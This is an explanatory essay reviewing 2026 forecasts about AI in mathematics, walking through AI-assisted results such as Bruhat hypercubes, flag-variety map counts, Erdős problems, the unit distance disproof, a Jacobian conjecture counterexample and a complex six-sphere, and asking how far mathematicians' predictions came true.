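The winning program was long, and much of its code did nothing. Jordan Ellenberg noticed that it became very simple when the number of cards was a power of 2. For example, eight cards and their places can be numbered from 0 to 7. Writing a place's number in three-digit binary and reading the digits backwards gives the card that goes there. Place 1 is 001, which backwards is 100, or 4, so it gets card 4. The full ordering is 0 4 2 6 1 5 3 7, and the upper end of the interval is the same list reversed. With 2ᵐ cards, this pair has a *d*-invariant of *m* × 2ᵐ⁻¹.

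| Number of cards | Team's earlier construction | AlphaEvolve's construction |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 8 | 12 | 12 |
| 16 | 28 | 32 |
| 32 | 60 | 80 |
| 1,024 | 2,044 | 5,120 |

The team had already found the same pair for eight cards on their own. They had not seen the binary pattern in it, and with eight cards it was no better than their own construction.

The mathematicians then found a structure that AlphaEvolve had not been asked to look for. For 8 and 16 cards, they noticed that a polynomial attached to the interval had exactly the form it would have for a hypercube. They worked out which orderings the interval contains and proved that it is a hypercube whenever the number of cards is a power of 2. It took them only a few days to understand why the construction worked.

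With four cards, numbered 0 to 3, the result is small enough to check by hand. The interval runs from 0213 to 3120 and contains every ordering in which the first two places hold one low card (0 or 1) and one high card (2 or 3). Four yes-or-no questions identify each of them:

- Are the first two cards in increasing order?
- Are the last two cards in increasing order?
- Does 0 come before 1?
- Does 2 come before 3?

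The answers are all yes for 0213 and all no for 3120. Each combination of answers belongs to exactly one ordering, so the 2⁴ = 16 combinations pick out 16 of the 24 possible orderings. These are the corners of a four-dimensional hypercube. For larger decks, a similar rule applies to halves, quarters, eighths and so on. A hypercube on the same cards can have at most twice the dimension of the one they found, because a larger one would need more corners than there are orderings.

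Ellenberg told Quanta Magazine that the team "had not anticipated" the gigantic hypercube. In their paper, however, Ellenberg and colleagues call the result "not completely surprising", because they had suspected that large *d*-invariants were related to large hypercubes. The question of how large such hypercubes can be goes back at least to Nathan Reading's 2002 doctoral thesis. Nobody asked AlphaEvolve this question, but the people reading its output knew enough to look for the answer.

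The orderings were not new either. Specialists in random sampling have long used them to spread points evenly over a square, for instance in financial calculations. The team searched AlphaEvolve's logs and found mentions of reversing binary digits but none of this sampling literature. Nobody seems to have noticed before that these orderings form a Bruhat interval, let alone a hypercube.

The logs also show that, earlier in the run, AlphaEvolve had dropped some programs that produced the right orderings for powers of 2 because they did badly on other deck sizes. A different scoring rule would have kept them. AlphaEvolve found the pattern again later, in a program that also did reasonably well on the other sizes. People chose the scoring rule, and their choice could easily have prevented the discovery.

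In the slides for his January lecture, *Can AI help us discover interesting mathematics?*, Geordie Williamson (2026) called this experience "unusual" and the only case he knew of in which AlphaEvolve had given a solution for general *n*. That may be too strict, since the Kakeya construction by Georgiev and colleagues works for infinitely many primes. But he was right that most of AlphaEvolve's results are good answers for only one size and are hard to interpret.

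In *A Massive hypercube hidden in the Bruhat Order, Found by AI* (2026), Libedinsky stresses that people wrote the complete proofs. The structure has also led to further research. *Hypercube Richardson varieties from magic words* (October 2026) proposes a general test for whether a Bruhat interval is a hypercube. The test is still a conjecture, though it holds for every hypercube on up to six cards.

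### Spheres in flag varieties

In the third project, an AI system wrote proofs that the mathematicians could learn from. In geometry, a flag is a series of nested spaces. In three dimensions, it consists of a line through a fixed point and a plane containing that line. The line can point in any direction and the plane can turn around it, so there are infinitely many flags. Together they form a space called the flag variety.

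Jim Bryan, Balázs Elek and Ravi Vakil were studying maps from a sphere into a flag variety. Such a map attaches a flag to each point of the sphere, and polynomials describe how the flag turns as the point moves. Polynomials of higher degree allow more complicated maps. All the maps with given degrees form a space of their own. Topologists already knew that this space comes to resemble the space of all continuous maps as the degrees go to infinity. The three mathematicians had evidence that some of the resemblance appears at quite low degrees.

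Their evidence came from counting. Geometers often replace the ordinary numbers with a finite number system of *q* elements, such as 0, 1 and 2 with arithmetic modulo 3, which makes the number of maps finite. In two dimensions, a flag is a line through the fixed point, and the simplest maps have the form *ax* + *b* with *a* not equal to 0. Modulo 3, there are two choices for *a* and three for *b*, so there are six maps. The conjectured formula for the number of maps of degree *d* in two dimensions, (*q* − 1) × *q*²ᵈ⁻¹, also gives six when *q* = 3 and *d* = 1.

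For flags in *n* + 1 dimensions, they conjectured that the number of maps equals the number of invertible *n*-by-*n* matrices times a power of *q*. The formula can fail unless the degrees are all different and increase in the right order. Computer calculations supported the conjecture, but the three had no proof.

They joined Freddie Manners and George Salafatinos, then at DeepMind, and tried the problem on Deep Think and on FullProof, an unpublished system that Salafatinos had built on Gemini. Neither system had internet access. The team gave the systems a series of questions, starting with easy special cases and ending with the full conjecture. Bryan, Elek and colleagues (2026) report in *The motivic class of the space of genus 0 maps* that no system got to the end of the original series without help.

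FullProof proved the conjecture for flags in three dimensions. It turned each map into two triples of polynomials that had to satisfy one equation, counted all such pairs, and removed those in which a triple had a common factor. It found that the number of maps is (*q* − 1)² × (*q* + 1) × *q* raised to the power 2*d*₁ + 2*d*₂ − 3. With *q* = 2 and degrees 1 and 2, for example, there are 24 maps. Vakil told Quanta Magazine that the proof was "very elegant, correct, beautifully written".

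The mathematicians found an idea in these solutions that they could use in every dimension. One can build a map into the flag variety one layer at a time, by first choosing how one of the nested spaces turns and then adding the next. The first layer can twist in different ways, but the AI's argument showed, in different terms, that for three-dimensional flags the number of ways to add the second layer is the same for every twist. The mathematicians saw that the same should be true at every layer in any dimension. They would then be able to count the maps by multiplying together one factor for each layer.

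The AI systems had failed to make this generalization, even with their own earlier solutions to work from. The team wrote a new ladder of questions that pointed towards the layer-by-layer strategy, and this time the systems proved the whole counting conjecture. They then extended the proof to a stronger statement which, roughly speaking, compares the spaces piece by piece and not just by the number of points. The team also asked whether a still stronger version held, in which the spaces have the same basic shape, and the model found a counterexample.

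The paper contains very little of this text. The authors wrote their own proof from scratch and put examples of the AI's work in an appendix, so in places the final argument only broadly resembles the AI's version. They also compared the output with earlier papers that Gemini had probably seen in training. Related work had probably made the problem easier for the AI, but the authors found no source very close to FullProof's proof. They described the proof as a real mixture of retrieval, generalization and innovation.

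Vakil was unsure whether to credit the team or the model. "Who is that idea due to?" he asked. He first said he believed he would have found the proof given enough time, but then hesitated and concluded that the paper might very possibly not have happened without the help.

According to the detailed account by Bryan and colleagues, the model used the key fact in a special case, but did not treat it as a general principle and could not extend it when asked. The mathematicians recognized the principle only after reading the model's proof. Two people who had worked this way would probably have shared the credit without much thought. Mathematicians have no such custom for software, and later in 2026 they argued openly about authorship. Ryu had faced the same choice in 2025 and, according to OpenAI, decided that ChatGPT was a tool and not a coauthor. In the hypercube paper, Ellenberg and colleagues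 wrote that Wagner had made essential contributions but could not be a coauthor "for technical reasons".

### Who did what, and what they expected

| | Nesterov's method | Bruhat hypercubes | Flag varieties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the question | Ryu, who picked a known open problem | Ellenberg and colleagues, who wanted large *d*-invariants | Bryan, Elek and Vakil, who had their own conjecture |
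| What AI contributed to the key idea | A flawed suggestion among many wrong ones | A program that produced the right orderings | A proof of a simpler case |
| What people contributed to the key idea | Seeing which suggestion was worth developing | Seeing the binary pattern and the hypercube | Seeing how to generalize the proof |
| Who produced the first full proof | ChatGPT and Ryu together | The mathematicians | The AI systems, after hints |
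| Who checked it | Ryu, then a student | The mathematicians | The authors, who rewrote it |

In all three projects, people chose the question and were responsible for the final proof. Credit for the key idea is harder to divide. Each time, the AI produced something valuable without indicating that it was, and an expert recognized it. A beginner with the same systems would probably have missed the binary pattern in the code or accepted one of ChatGPT's many wrong proofs. Kakaes picked these three successes because they were worth writing about, but Williamson told Quanta that such experiments fail most of the time.

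From their experience, the participants expected AI to make mathematicians faster and more adventurous. Williamson said he could now run an experiment in 20 minutes that would have taken him two weeks two years earlier. Ellenberg and colleagues pointed out that an individual researcher could afford the computing. Vakil expected AI to let mathematicians do things they had not had time for. In his lecture, Williamson called AI for mathematics "very much in its infancy".

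Ryu made the strongest prediction, telling Kakaes that substantial discoveries with AI's help would come within about a year. In their paper, Jang and Ryu predicted that language models would help people with problems whose solutions are difficult even in hindsight, though they admitted that their own solution was not. But none of these mathematicians suggested that AI would soon choose the questions or work without experts.

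By August 2026 Ryu had handed more of the work in his own field, optimization, to computers. Kim, Ryu and Das Gupta (2026) built AutoOPT, a system for inventing optimization methods like Nesterov's. Numerical software first designs a method, then language models find an exact description of it and a proof that it converges, and the proof assistant Lean checks the result. One of the methods they found this way reduces the slope of a function at the best possible rate. Ten months earlier Ryu had spent his evenings looking for errors in ChatGPT's proofs. In AutoOPT Lean does that checking, and people interpret the final result and write it up.

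## Did AI make substantial discoveries within a year?

Ernest Ryu made the most immediate forecast in Quanta Magazine's April feature. He called the "velocity of the improvement" staggering. If it continued for another year, "two or three model releases down the line", he expected "really, really impressive, substantial discoveries assisted by AI".

Kakaes had seen no "world-beating breakthrough" by then. Ryu was modest about his own proof, saying it was good enough for a top optimization journal and that he knew ten people who would very much appreciate it. A substantial discovery would have to matter to far more than ten mathematicians.

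Ryu was extrapolating from the models' rapid recent progress. In the summer of 2025 he was using language models to fill gaps in his lecture notes, and by October he had proved a theorem with one. The extrapolation would have failed if the models had stopped improving, and could have failed if they had improved only on problems with short solutions. Castelvecchi (2026) reported in *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?* that models in the spring could produce proofs of three or four pages at most. Thang Luong of Google DeepMind expected ten-page proofs soon, but said that hundred-page proofs were beyond the models. Daniel Litt was puzzled that systems with superhuman knowledge and strong reasoning were not already making big discoveries, and wondered whether people had some "secret sauce" that the models lacked.

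### Erdős problem 1196

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed thousands of problems. In April 2026 Liam Price gave one of them to GPT-5.4 Pro, a model at least two releases newer than the one Ryu had used. Price was 23 and had no advanced training, according to Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem*. He used a single prompt and, according to heise online's *Creative solution*, did not know which problem he had solved. A reader copied the prompt into pr337h4m's discussion thread, *Amateur armed with ChatGPT solves an Erdős problem*. The prompt told the model not to search the internet and asked for a "non-trivial, creative" proof, which the model took 80 minutes to produce.

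The problem is about primitive sets, such as the primes or {4, 6, 9}, in which no number divides another. To measure such a set, mathematicians add up 1/(*a* log *a*) for every member *a*. In 1966 Erdős, András Sárközy and Endre Szemerédi conjectured that if all the members are large, the total can barely exceed 1. Jared Duker Lichtman of Stanford had proved the best previous limit, about 1.399. *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains* (Alexeev, Barreto and colleagues, 2026) lowered it to 1 plus a term that shrinks to 0 as the smallest member grows.

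Their method starts with a whole number and repeatedly divides it by prime powers chosen at random. From 12, the next number is 6 (28 percent probability), 3 (28 percent) or 4 (44 percent). Each number in the chain divides the one before it, so a primitive set can contain at most one of them. The proof builds random chains that pass through each large number *a* with a probability of about 1/(*a* log *a*). Adding these probabilities over a primitive set gives the average number of its members on a chain, which cannot exceed 1.

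Earlier specialists had in effect always divided by the largest prime factor, which gives one fixed chain, such as 12, 4, 2, 1. Lichtman compared the new approach to a chess opening that people had overlooked because of "human aesthetics and convention". According to Terence Tao, the model did not use the language of probability and only implicitly linked whole numbers to random processes. The method also settled other conjectures in the area, including a second one from 1966 that GPT-5.4 Pro proved in a similar run.

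Price could not check the proof himself. Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate who worked with him, had it translated into Lean with software from the startup Math Inc., and Tao, Lichtman and other specialists helped write the paper. Litt called the result "reasonably interesting", which he had not said of AI's earlier solutions to Erdős problems.

### The unit distance problem

On 20 May OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved a much better-known conjecture, which Erdős made in 1946. It concerns how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart when *n* points are placed on a plane. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* gives an example with nine points spaced one unit apart, which form eight such pairs in a row and 12 in a three-by-three grid. A large square grid gives about 2*n* pairs, because each inner point has four neighbours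 at distance 1 and counting neighbours counts every pair twice.

Erdős saw that longer distances in a grid can occur in more directions. Going one step across and two up covers a distance of √5, as does going two across and one up. Since each step can go left or right and up or down, there are eight such moves. If the grid is shrunk until √5 becomes 1, each inner point has eight neighbours at distance 1 instead of four. Multiplying the squared distance by another suitable prime doubles the number of neighbours again.

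| Squared distance that becomes 1 | New prime factor | Neighbours of each inner point |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 8 |
| 65 | 13 | 16 |
| 1,105 | 17 | 32 |
| 32,045 | 29 | 64 |

Longer distances need a larger grid. Each doubling multiplies the number of points required by roughly the new prime, and each new prime is larger than the last. The number of pairs per point therefore grows without limit, but ever more slowly. In the notation of OpenAI (2026), the total number of pairs is *n* to the power 1 + *C*/log log *n*, where *C* is a constant and *C*/log log *n* shrinks towards 0 as *n* grows.

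Erdős guessed that nobody could do essentially better, and eventually offered $500 for a proof or disproof. Most experts agreed with him. In *Erdős's unit-distance conjecture is false*, Morrison attributes their agreement partly to a recent theorem that a similar limit holds for most other ways of measuring distance. The best proven upper limit, from 1984, is a constant times *n* to the power 4/3.

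OpenAI's model found arrangements with at least *n* to the power 1 + δ pairs, where δ is a fixed number greater than 0. However small δ is, these arrangements have more pairs than Erdős's grid once the number of points is large enough. If δ is 0.014, the number of pairs per point doubles each time the number of points grows by a factor of about 3 × 10²¹. Erdős's grid eventually needs a larger factor than that for each further doubling.

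### The number theory behind it

The point (*a*, *b*) of a grid can stand for the complex number *a* + *b*i, where i is the square root of −1. In this number system 5 is no longer prime, because it equals (2 + i)(2 − i), and 13 equals (3 + 2i)(3 − 2i). The factors come in mirror-image pairs. Swapping a factor for its mirror image changes the direction of a product but not its length:

(2 + i)(3 + 2i) = 4 + 7i

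(2 + i)(3 − 2i) = 8 − i

Both results are √65 away from 0. With *k* pairs of factors, there are 2ᵏ ways to choose one factor from each pair, which gives at least 2ᵏ directions.

The model moved to larger number systems. Adding √3, for instance, gives the numbers *a* + *b*i + *c*√3 + *d*i√3, which form a four-dimensional grid. In that system 13 breaks into four factors instead of two. Tao compared the old and new constructions on his blog What's new, in *A digestion of unit distance constructions* (2026), using a rough count. If the primes are all of about the size *T*, the construction needs about *n* = *T*ᵏ points, and each point has about

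2ᵏ = *n*ˢ partners, where *s* = log 2 ÷ log *T*.

Erdős stayed in one number system, so he could increase *k* only by using more primes, which made *T* grow and *s* shrink towards 0. The model kept the primes fixed and enlarged the number system, so the same primes broke into more and more factors while *T* and *s* stayed the same.

The rough count leaves out two problems, either of which could cancel the gain. In larger number systems, the grid can become sparser, and numbers can factor in more than one way, so some combinations of factors do not correspond to an actual number. The model controlled both problems with a theorem that Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich proved in the 1960s. The theorem gives an infinite tower of ever larger number systems in which both problems stay small enough for the gain to survive. The final step flattens the points in a bounded region of the high-dimensional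 grid onto the plane.

In Alon, Bloom and colleagues' *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026), Will Sawin of Princeton explained why people had missed this. Replacing Erdős's number system with another of fixed size gives the same bound, so nothing suggests that a series of growing systems would do better. Jacob Tsimerman of the University of Toronto had tried and failed to find a counterexample using systems of limited size. He had thought of letting the size grow, but found it "a very scary dynamic" that often doesn't work out.

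### Checking and improving the proof

The model was a general-purpose one that OpenAI was testing on a collection of Erdős problems. According to Sawin's *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* (2026), Lijie Chen of OpenAI ran the model, and Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney checked its answer. The model produced the mathematics in one attempt, and people then improved the writing with Codex, another OpenAI tool. Nine outside mathematicians confirmed the proof and published a shorter version.

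The original proof gave no value for δ. The online record *Erdős unit distance exponent* shows how quickly others supplied one.

| Value of δ | Date | Who found it |
|---|---|---|
| 6.24 × 10⁻³⁸ | 20 May | Alon and colleagues |
| 0.014 | By 21 May | Sawin |
| 0.0318 | 21 May | A forum user, with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro |
| 0.0358 | About 25 May | Naslund, with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro |

The record marks the forum results as unverified, but in July Tao gave 0.0358 as the known value of δ. Sawin showed that this general method cannot give a δ above about 0.243.

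Mathematicians also applied the ideas to other problems. By the end of May, four mathematicians, including Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester, had used related number systems to disprove a version of Erdős's sum-product conjecture, which Bloom (2026) describes in *Sum-product, unit distances, and number fields*. In July, *The sharp exponent for the minimal distance problem* (2026) extended the approach to another question in geometry, and its author credited the decisive new idea entirely to GPT-5.6 Pro.

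Timothy Gowers of Cambridge, a Fields medallist, wrote that he would have recommended the unit distance paper to the *Annals of Mathematics* "without any hesitation", and that no earlier AI proof had come close. Litt considered it the first autonomous AI result that was exciting in itself and not just as a sign of things to come. Bloom had put the problem on a list of Erdős's ten best on 16 April. He had expected AI to make progress on some of the ten eventually, but not within about a month.

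### The Jacobian conjecture

The next famous conjecture to be resolved came from algebraic geometry. A polynomial map turns a list of numbers into another list of the same length, using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. For example, one polynomial map sends (*x*, *y*) to (*x* + *y*², *y*), and another reverses it by subtracting *y*². The Jacobian determinant measures how much a map stretches or shrinks the space around each point. Where it is not 0, the map has an inverse near that point. In 1939 Ott-Heinrich Keller asked whether a polynomial map must have a polynomial inverse if its determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere. The Jacobian conjecture is that it must, and Tao called it "notorious" in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), also on What's new.

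On 19 July Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic and Harvard, announced on X that the conjecture was false. He had used Claude Fable 5, as Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports. The counterexample, which *On the Density of Polynomial Mappings Satisfying the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026) prints in full, turns (*x*, *y*, *z*) into these three numbers:

(1 + *xy*)³*z* + *y*²(1 + *xy*)(4 + 3*xy*)

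*y* + 3*x*(1 + *xy*)²*z* + 3*xy*²(4 + 3*xy*)

2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z*

The determinant is −2 everywhere, yet the map sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same point, (−1/4, 0, 0), so it cannot have an inverse. School arithmetic is enough to check this. At the second point, for example, 1 + *xy* and 4 + 3*xy* both equal −1/2, so the first formula gives −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4, and the other two give 0. Adding variables that the map leaves unchanged produces a counterexample in every higher dimension. The two-variable case was still open in November, according to *Ramification divisors and twisted Nambu brackets of Keller maps* (2026).

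Akhil Mathew of the University of Chicago had suggested the problem to Alpöge. Others had checked the map in Lean by the next morning, and *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) confirmed it with a different proof assistant. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London told Roytburg (2026), in *Mathematicians grapple with a 'very rapid and very unsettling change'*, that it was "a big day". Mathew was more reserved, saying that one could check that the answer was correct, "but it would be nice to be able to tell a story".

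Mathematicians soon found much of that story. *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two* (Gao, 2026) credits Gallagher with an infinite family of counterexamples on 20 July and Speyer with a geometric explanation on 23 July. The map sweeps along the tangent lines of a curve. Several tangents can pass through one point, so several inputs can lead to one output. Van den Essen, who had published a book on the conjecture 26 years earlier, followed in September with *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026).

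### The six-dimensional sphere

Buzzard also told Roytburg that AI could not yet write a delicate 150-page proof. A month later, Alpöge posted a 108-page manuscript that Claude had produced under his direction. The manuscript answered a question Heinz Hopf raised in the 1940s about complex structures on spheres.

A complex structure on a sphere is a way to cover it with patches and label the points of each patch with complex numbers, so that the labels fit together smoothly, in a strict sense, where patches overlap. An ordinary sphere needs one complex number per point, and a six-dimensional sphere would need three. By the early 1950s mathematicians had ruled out complex structures on spheres of every dimension except two and six. The manuscript, which Alpöge announced on 23 August, constructs one in dimension six.

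*Oka Geometry of Complex Six-Spheres* (2026) outlines the construction, which attaches a torus, here a four-dimensional relative of the surface of a doughnut, to every point of an ordinary sphere except three. It then fills the three gaps in a way that determines the overall shape, and the right choices produce a six-dimensional sphere. Engel (2026) writes in *Complex structures on $S^6$* that this contradicts a published result from the 1990s, which ruled out any structure of this kind. Experts now think the older result is wrong.

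The paper took longer to check than the Jacobian conjecture result. Mohammed Abouzaid of Stanford told Kakaes that it was "so poorly written that it will take a while to check", and Alpöge admitted that the write-up was his fault. Philip Engel of the University of Illinois Chicago did enough of the computations to convince himself, then wrote a clearer account. Boris Alexeev of OpenAI produced a formal proof of a version of the statement. Engel said that without AI, "maybe we all would have died not knowing the answer" to the original question.

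By the autumn, specialists were building on the result. In *A two-parameter family of complex structures on $S^6$* (2026), Viaclovsky used Engel's version to construct structures different from Claude's. In October, Viaclovsky's *Combs and complex structures on the six-sphere* (2026) credited the original construction with settling the six-dimensional sphere case of a much broader conjecture by Shing-Tung Yau.

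### Why Erdős's problems fell first

The first successes owed much to a website that Bloom started in 2023. He collected Erdős's problems, which were scattered over more than 1,000 papers, and worked out what the unclear ones meant. By August 2026 the site listed 565 solved problems and 652 open ones, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*. AI companies and amateurs could work through the list, and other users could catch their mistakes. On Christmas morning 2025 Barreto posted what he and Price thought was their first success, a solution to problem 333. Within hours another user pointed out that Erdős had published a solution in 1977. In January 2026 they solved problem 728, which had no earlier published solution.

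Most of the problems are in number theory, combinatorics and graph theory, which have proved easier for language models than other fields. The problems also vary widely in difficulty, so a model with uneven abilities has a fair chance of solving some. In May a DeepMind team reported that its best agent had solved 9 of 353, or about 2.5 percent, for a few hundred dollars per problem.

This suggested that progress elsewhere would be slower. In his comments on the unit distance proof, Litt wrote that many people in his own area, algebraic and arithmetic geometry, work on long research programmes instead of separate problems. Well-known questions there can seldom be solved by a clever argument without new theory. AI had made little difference to the area so far, though he didn't expect that to last. Within two months, AI had settled the Jacobian conjecture.

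A problem's field therefore seems to have been less of a barrier to AI than it looked in the spring. But the Jacobian and six-sphere questions, like Erdős's problems, are short and precise, and a single example could answer each one. The summer's results are much weaker evidence of how AI would do in research where the main task is to work out the right theory.

### Objections to counting these results

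Three of these results are examples or counterexamples, and many mathematicians would have been more impressed by a general proof. Gowers misheard the unit distance news and thought the model had proved Erdős right. He spent an evening wondering whether it would soon be "all over for mathematicians", and was relieved when he learned that it had found a counterexample. A computer might find a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky, whereas a proof would probably have needed a major new idea.

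Gowers suggested measuring a proof's difficulty by the hints an expert would need to reconstruct it. For the unit distance problem, the list of hints might be fairly short: look for a counterexample, generalize the grid to other number systems, then try a series of growing systems while keeping the primes small. Melanie Matchett Wood of Harvard thought the experts who studied the AI's proof would have found a counterexample if they had spent the same time looking for one.

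But Wood added that without the AI, nobody would have had a reason to bring those experts together. The first hint also contradicted what nearly everyone believed. Tsimerman, who had tried and failed, warned that it is "always tempting to look at a completed proof and declare it obvious". The objection does not apply to problem 1196, where the model proved a general statement with a method that turned out to have many other uses.

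A second objection is that the companies chose what to announce. OpenAI showed outsiders only an edited version of the model's reasoning, and Wood pointed out that we can't tell from one success how often AI has wrongly claimed a proof. This is a strong reason not to infer from these results that AI is reliable. It matters much less for Ryu's forecast, because he predicted that discoveries would come, not that most attempts would succeed.

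Litt told Scientific American that the model had been lucky to find a case where experts had missed something, though he guessed that such cases were not rare. Later work supports that guess. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) reports that a system built on Gemini 3.1 Pro arrived at the same central approach to the unit distance problem without internet access. The system's developers already knew the problem was solvable when they chose it, but a second company's model could evidently find the idea too.

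### How early the forecast came true

Ryu's forecast had come true by 20 May, five weeks after the feature appeared and about seven months after the earliest possible start of his one-year period. The unit distance result met the standard of a leading journal, answered a question that a whole field had worked on and soon led to other theorems. None of the four results provided a deep new theory, which a stricter standard might require, but Ryu did not promise one.

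His word "assisted" suits the Jacobian conjecture and the six-sphere reasonably well, since a professional mathematician was directing Claude. It understates AI's role in the other two results, where GPT-5.4 Pro and OpenAI's internal model each produced a complete proof after being given the problem, with no further mathematical help. People, often using AI, then checked and simplified the proofs and worked out what else the ideas could be used for.

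## Were the hardest problems out of AI's reach?

Terence Tao and Igor Pak doubted in the April feature that AI could solve the greatest problems in mathematics. By the end of November, AI had helped solve the most famous of them. This counts more against Pak's view than Tao's, because Tao was describing the models of the time, while Pak was predicting what AI would be unable to do for centuries.

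### What Tao and Pak claimed

Tao compared mathematics to a range of tall mountains and foothills. People climb slowly, but they can plan a route to a distant summit. He likened the AI models he knew to jumping robots, which could sometimes get to the top of a six-foot wall that no person could climb but could not plan a long route. Tao imagined the jumps growing to 10 or even 100 feet, but he told Quanta Magazine that "the little jumping robots are nowhere near the Mount Everests of math."

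He said the models were far from solving the greatest problems because they lacked long-term planning. He set no date and did not rule out that later models would learn to plan. If a model did solve one of these problems, however, then either it had planned its approach, a person had planned the approach for it, or somebody had misjudged how hard the problem was.

In Kakaes's paraphrase, Pak thought that certain Everests would stay unresolved for centuries, such as whether sums like π + e can be written as fractions. "I'm really doubtful AI can make any dents there at all," Pak said, though he was quite positive that people would work it out eventually if humanity survived. This forecast goes much further than Tao's remark, because Pak was talking about future AI and doubted it could make even partial progress. It also covers fewer problems, since Pak spoke only of certain Everests, and π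 + e is the only example in the article.

### Why nobody knows whether π + e is a fraction

Hardly anyone believes that π + e, which begins 5.85987, is a fraction of two whole numbers, but nobody can prove that it isn't. Neither π nor e is such a fraction, but two irrational numbers can add up to one, as π and 4 − π add up to 4. Calculating more decimals does not help, since every finite string of digits is also the beginning of some fraction's decimal expansion.

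Another way of writing numbers makes the difficulty easier to see. Any number can be written as a whole number plus *d*₂/2! + *d*₃/3! + *d*₄/4! and so on. Here *N*! means 1 × 2 × … × *N*, and the digit *d*ₙ at place *N* can be anything from 0 to *N* − 1. A fraction's digits eventually become all 0 or, in an equivalent form, all *N* − 1, just as 0.5 can also be written as 0.4999… In this system e is 2 followed by all 1s, so it cannot be a fraction. For π + e to be a fraction, the digits of π would eventually all have to be *N* − 2, so that adding the 1 from e gives *N* − 1 at every place. *Tail Criteria, No-Go Audits, and Apéry-Type Certificate Obstructions* (2026) proves that the two conditions are equivalent.

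| Place *N* | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit of e | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Digit of π | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Digit π would need | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |

After the first place, π does not follow the pattern at all. But the pattern could start after a trillion places, and nobody knows enough about these digits to rule that out.

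Mathematicians can prove something about π + e and πe together. A number is algebraic if it solves a polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, as √2 solves *x*² − 2 = 0, and transcendental if it solves none. Charles Hermite proved in 1873 that e is transcendental, and Ferdinand von Lindemann proved the same of π in 1882. Now consider the polynomial

(*x* − π)(*x* − e) = *x*² − (π + e)*x* + πe

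If π + e and πe were both algebraic, all the coefficients on the right would be algebraic, and the solutions of such an equation are always algebraic too. But the solutions are π and e, which are not algebraic. So at least one of π + e and πe is transcendental, and therefore not a fraction.

The argument does not show which one, because it uses only the fact that π and e are transcendental, and for other pairs of transcendental numbers either the sum or the product can be algebraic. For example, π and 4 − π have an algebraic sum and a transcendental product, while π and 1/π have a transcendental sum and a product of 1. Deciding the case of π and e requires a fact about how these two particular numbers are related.

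If Schanuel's conjecture from the 1960s is true, π + e can't equal a fraction. *Constant-Depth Rational-Weight GNNs and their Connection to Schanuel's Conjecture* (2026) gives the exact statement. Take *n* complex numbers, none of which is a sum of fractional multiples of the others, and raise e to the power of each. According to the conjecture, at least *n* of the 2*n* numbers, originals and powers together, are independent, meaning that no polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients links them. For 1 and iπ, the four numbers are 1, iπ, e and e to the power iπ, which equals −1. Since 1 and −1 can't be among the independent ones, iπ and e would have to be. Then no such equation could link π and e, including one that sets π + e equal to a fraction.

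Mathematicians have proved the conjecture when the original *n* numbers are algebraic, but iπ is not algebraic, so that proof does not cover it. James Ax also proved a version for functions instead of numbers, as *Transcending Algebraic Geometry* (2026) recounts. New methods have been rare. In *An introduction to the strategy of transcendence proofs*, Waldschmidt (2026) calls Hermite's 1873 proof the model for most proofs that constants such as π are transcendental.

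No one appears to have announced a solution by early December 2026. *Tail Criteria*, from June, treats the problem as open, and the two papers that state Schanuel's conjecture still listed it as a conjecture in October.

### A singularity in the Navier–Stokes equations

The first of Tao's Everests to be solved was in his own field. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how a fluid such as water moves. At every point, the velocity changes because the fluid carries its own motion along, pressure pushes it, friction slows it, and sometimes an outside force acts on it. The Millennium Prize problem asks whether a three-dimensional flow that starts out smooth must stay smooth forever. If not, its speed could become infinite after a finite time, which mathematicians call a singularity or blowup.

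The solution to a simple equation can blow up, which means it grows without limit in a finite time. Suppose a quantity starts at 1 and always grows at a rate equal to its own square. It reaches 2 after half a second, 10 after 0.9 seconds and 100 after 0.99 seconds, and it has no finite value at one second. In a fluid, friction works against this kind of growth. But if a whirl of fluid shrinks to half its width and moves twice as fast, friction becomes eight times as strong, and so does the effect that concentrates the motion. The smaller whirl also needs only half the energy. So neither friction nor the conservation of energy obviously prevents a series of ever smaller and faster whirls.

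On 8 September OpenAI announced a proof that a singularity can form. According to Kakaes, 10,000 agents directed by OpenAI's mathematicians had found the proof. Awan (2026), in *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics' Biggest Problems?*, reports that they took 88 hours. If all the agents ran throughout, that comes to 880,000 hours of work, or about a century for a single agent running continuously.

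An argument about credit began at once. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, OpenAI's main competitor, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University were working on a rival proof. In August they had used AI to find a singularity in the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction. Tao (2026) wrote on Mastodon that the two had spent weeks reworking the arguments into an acceptable form, but "had to release far earlier than planned due to external events". They published the day before OpenAI's announcement. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that critics accused OpenAI of bullying the pair.

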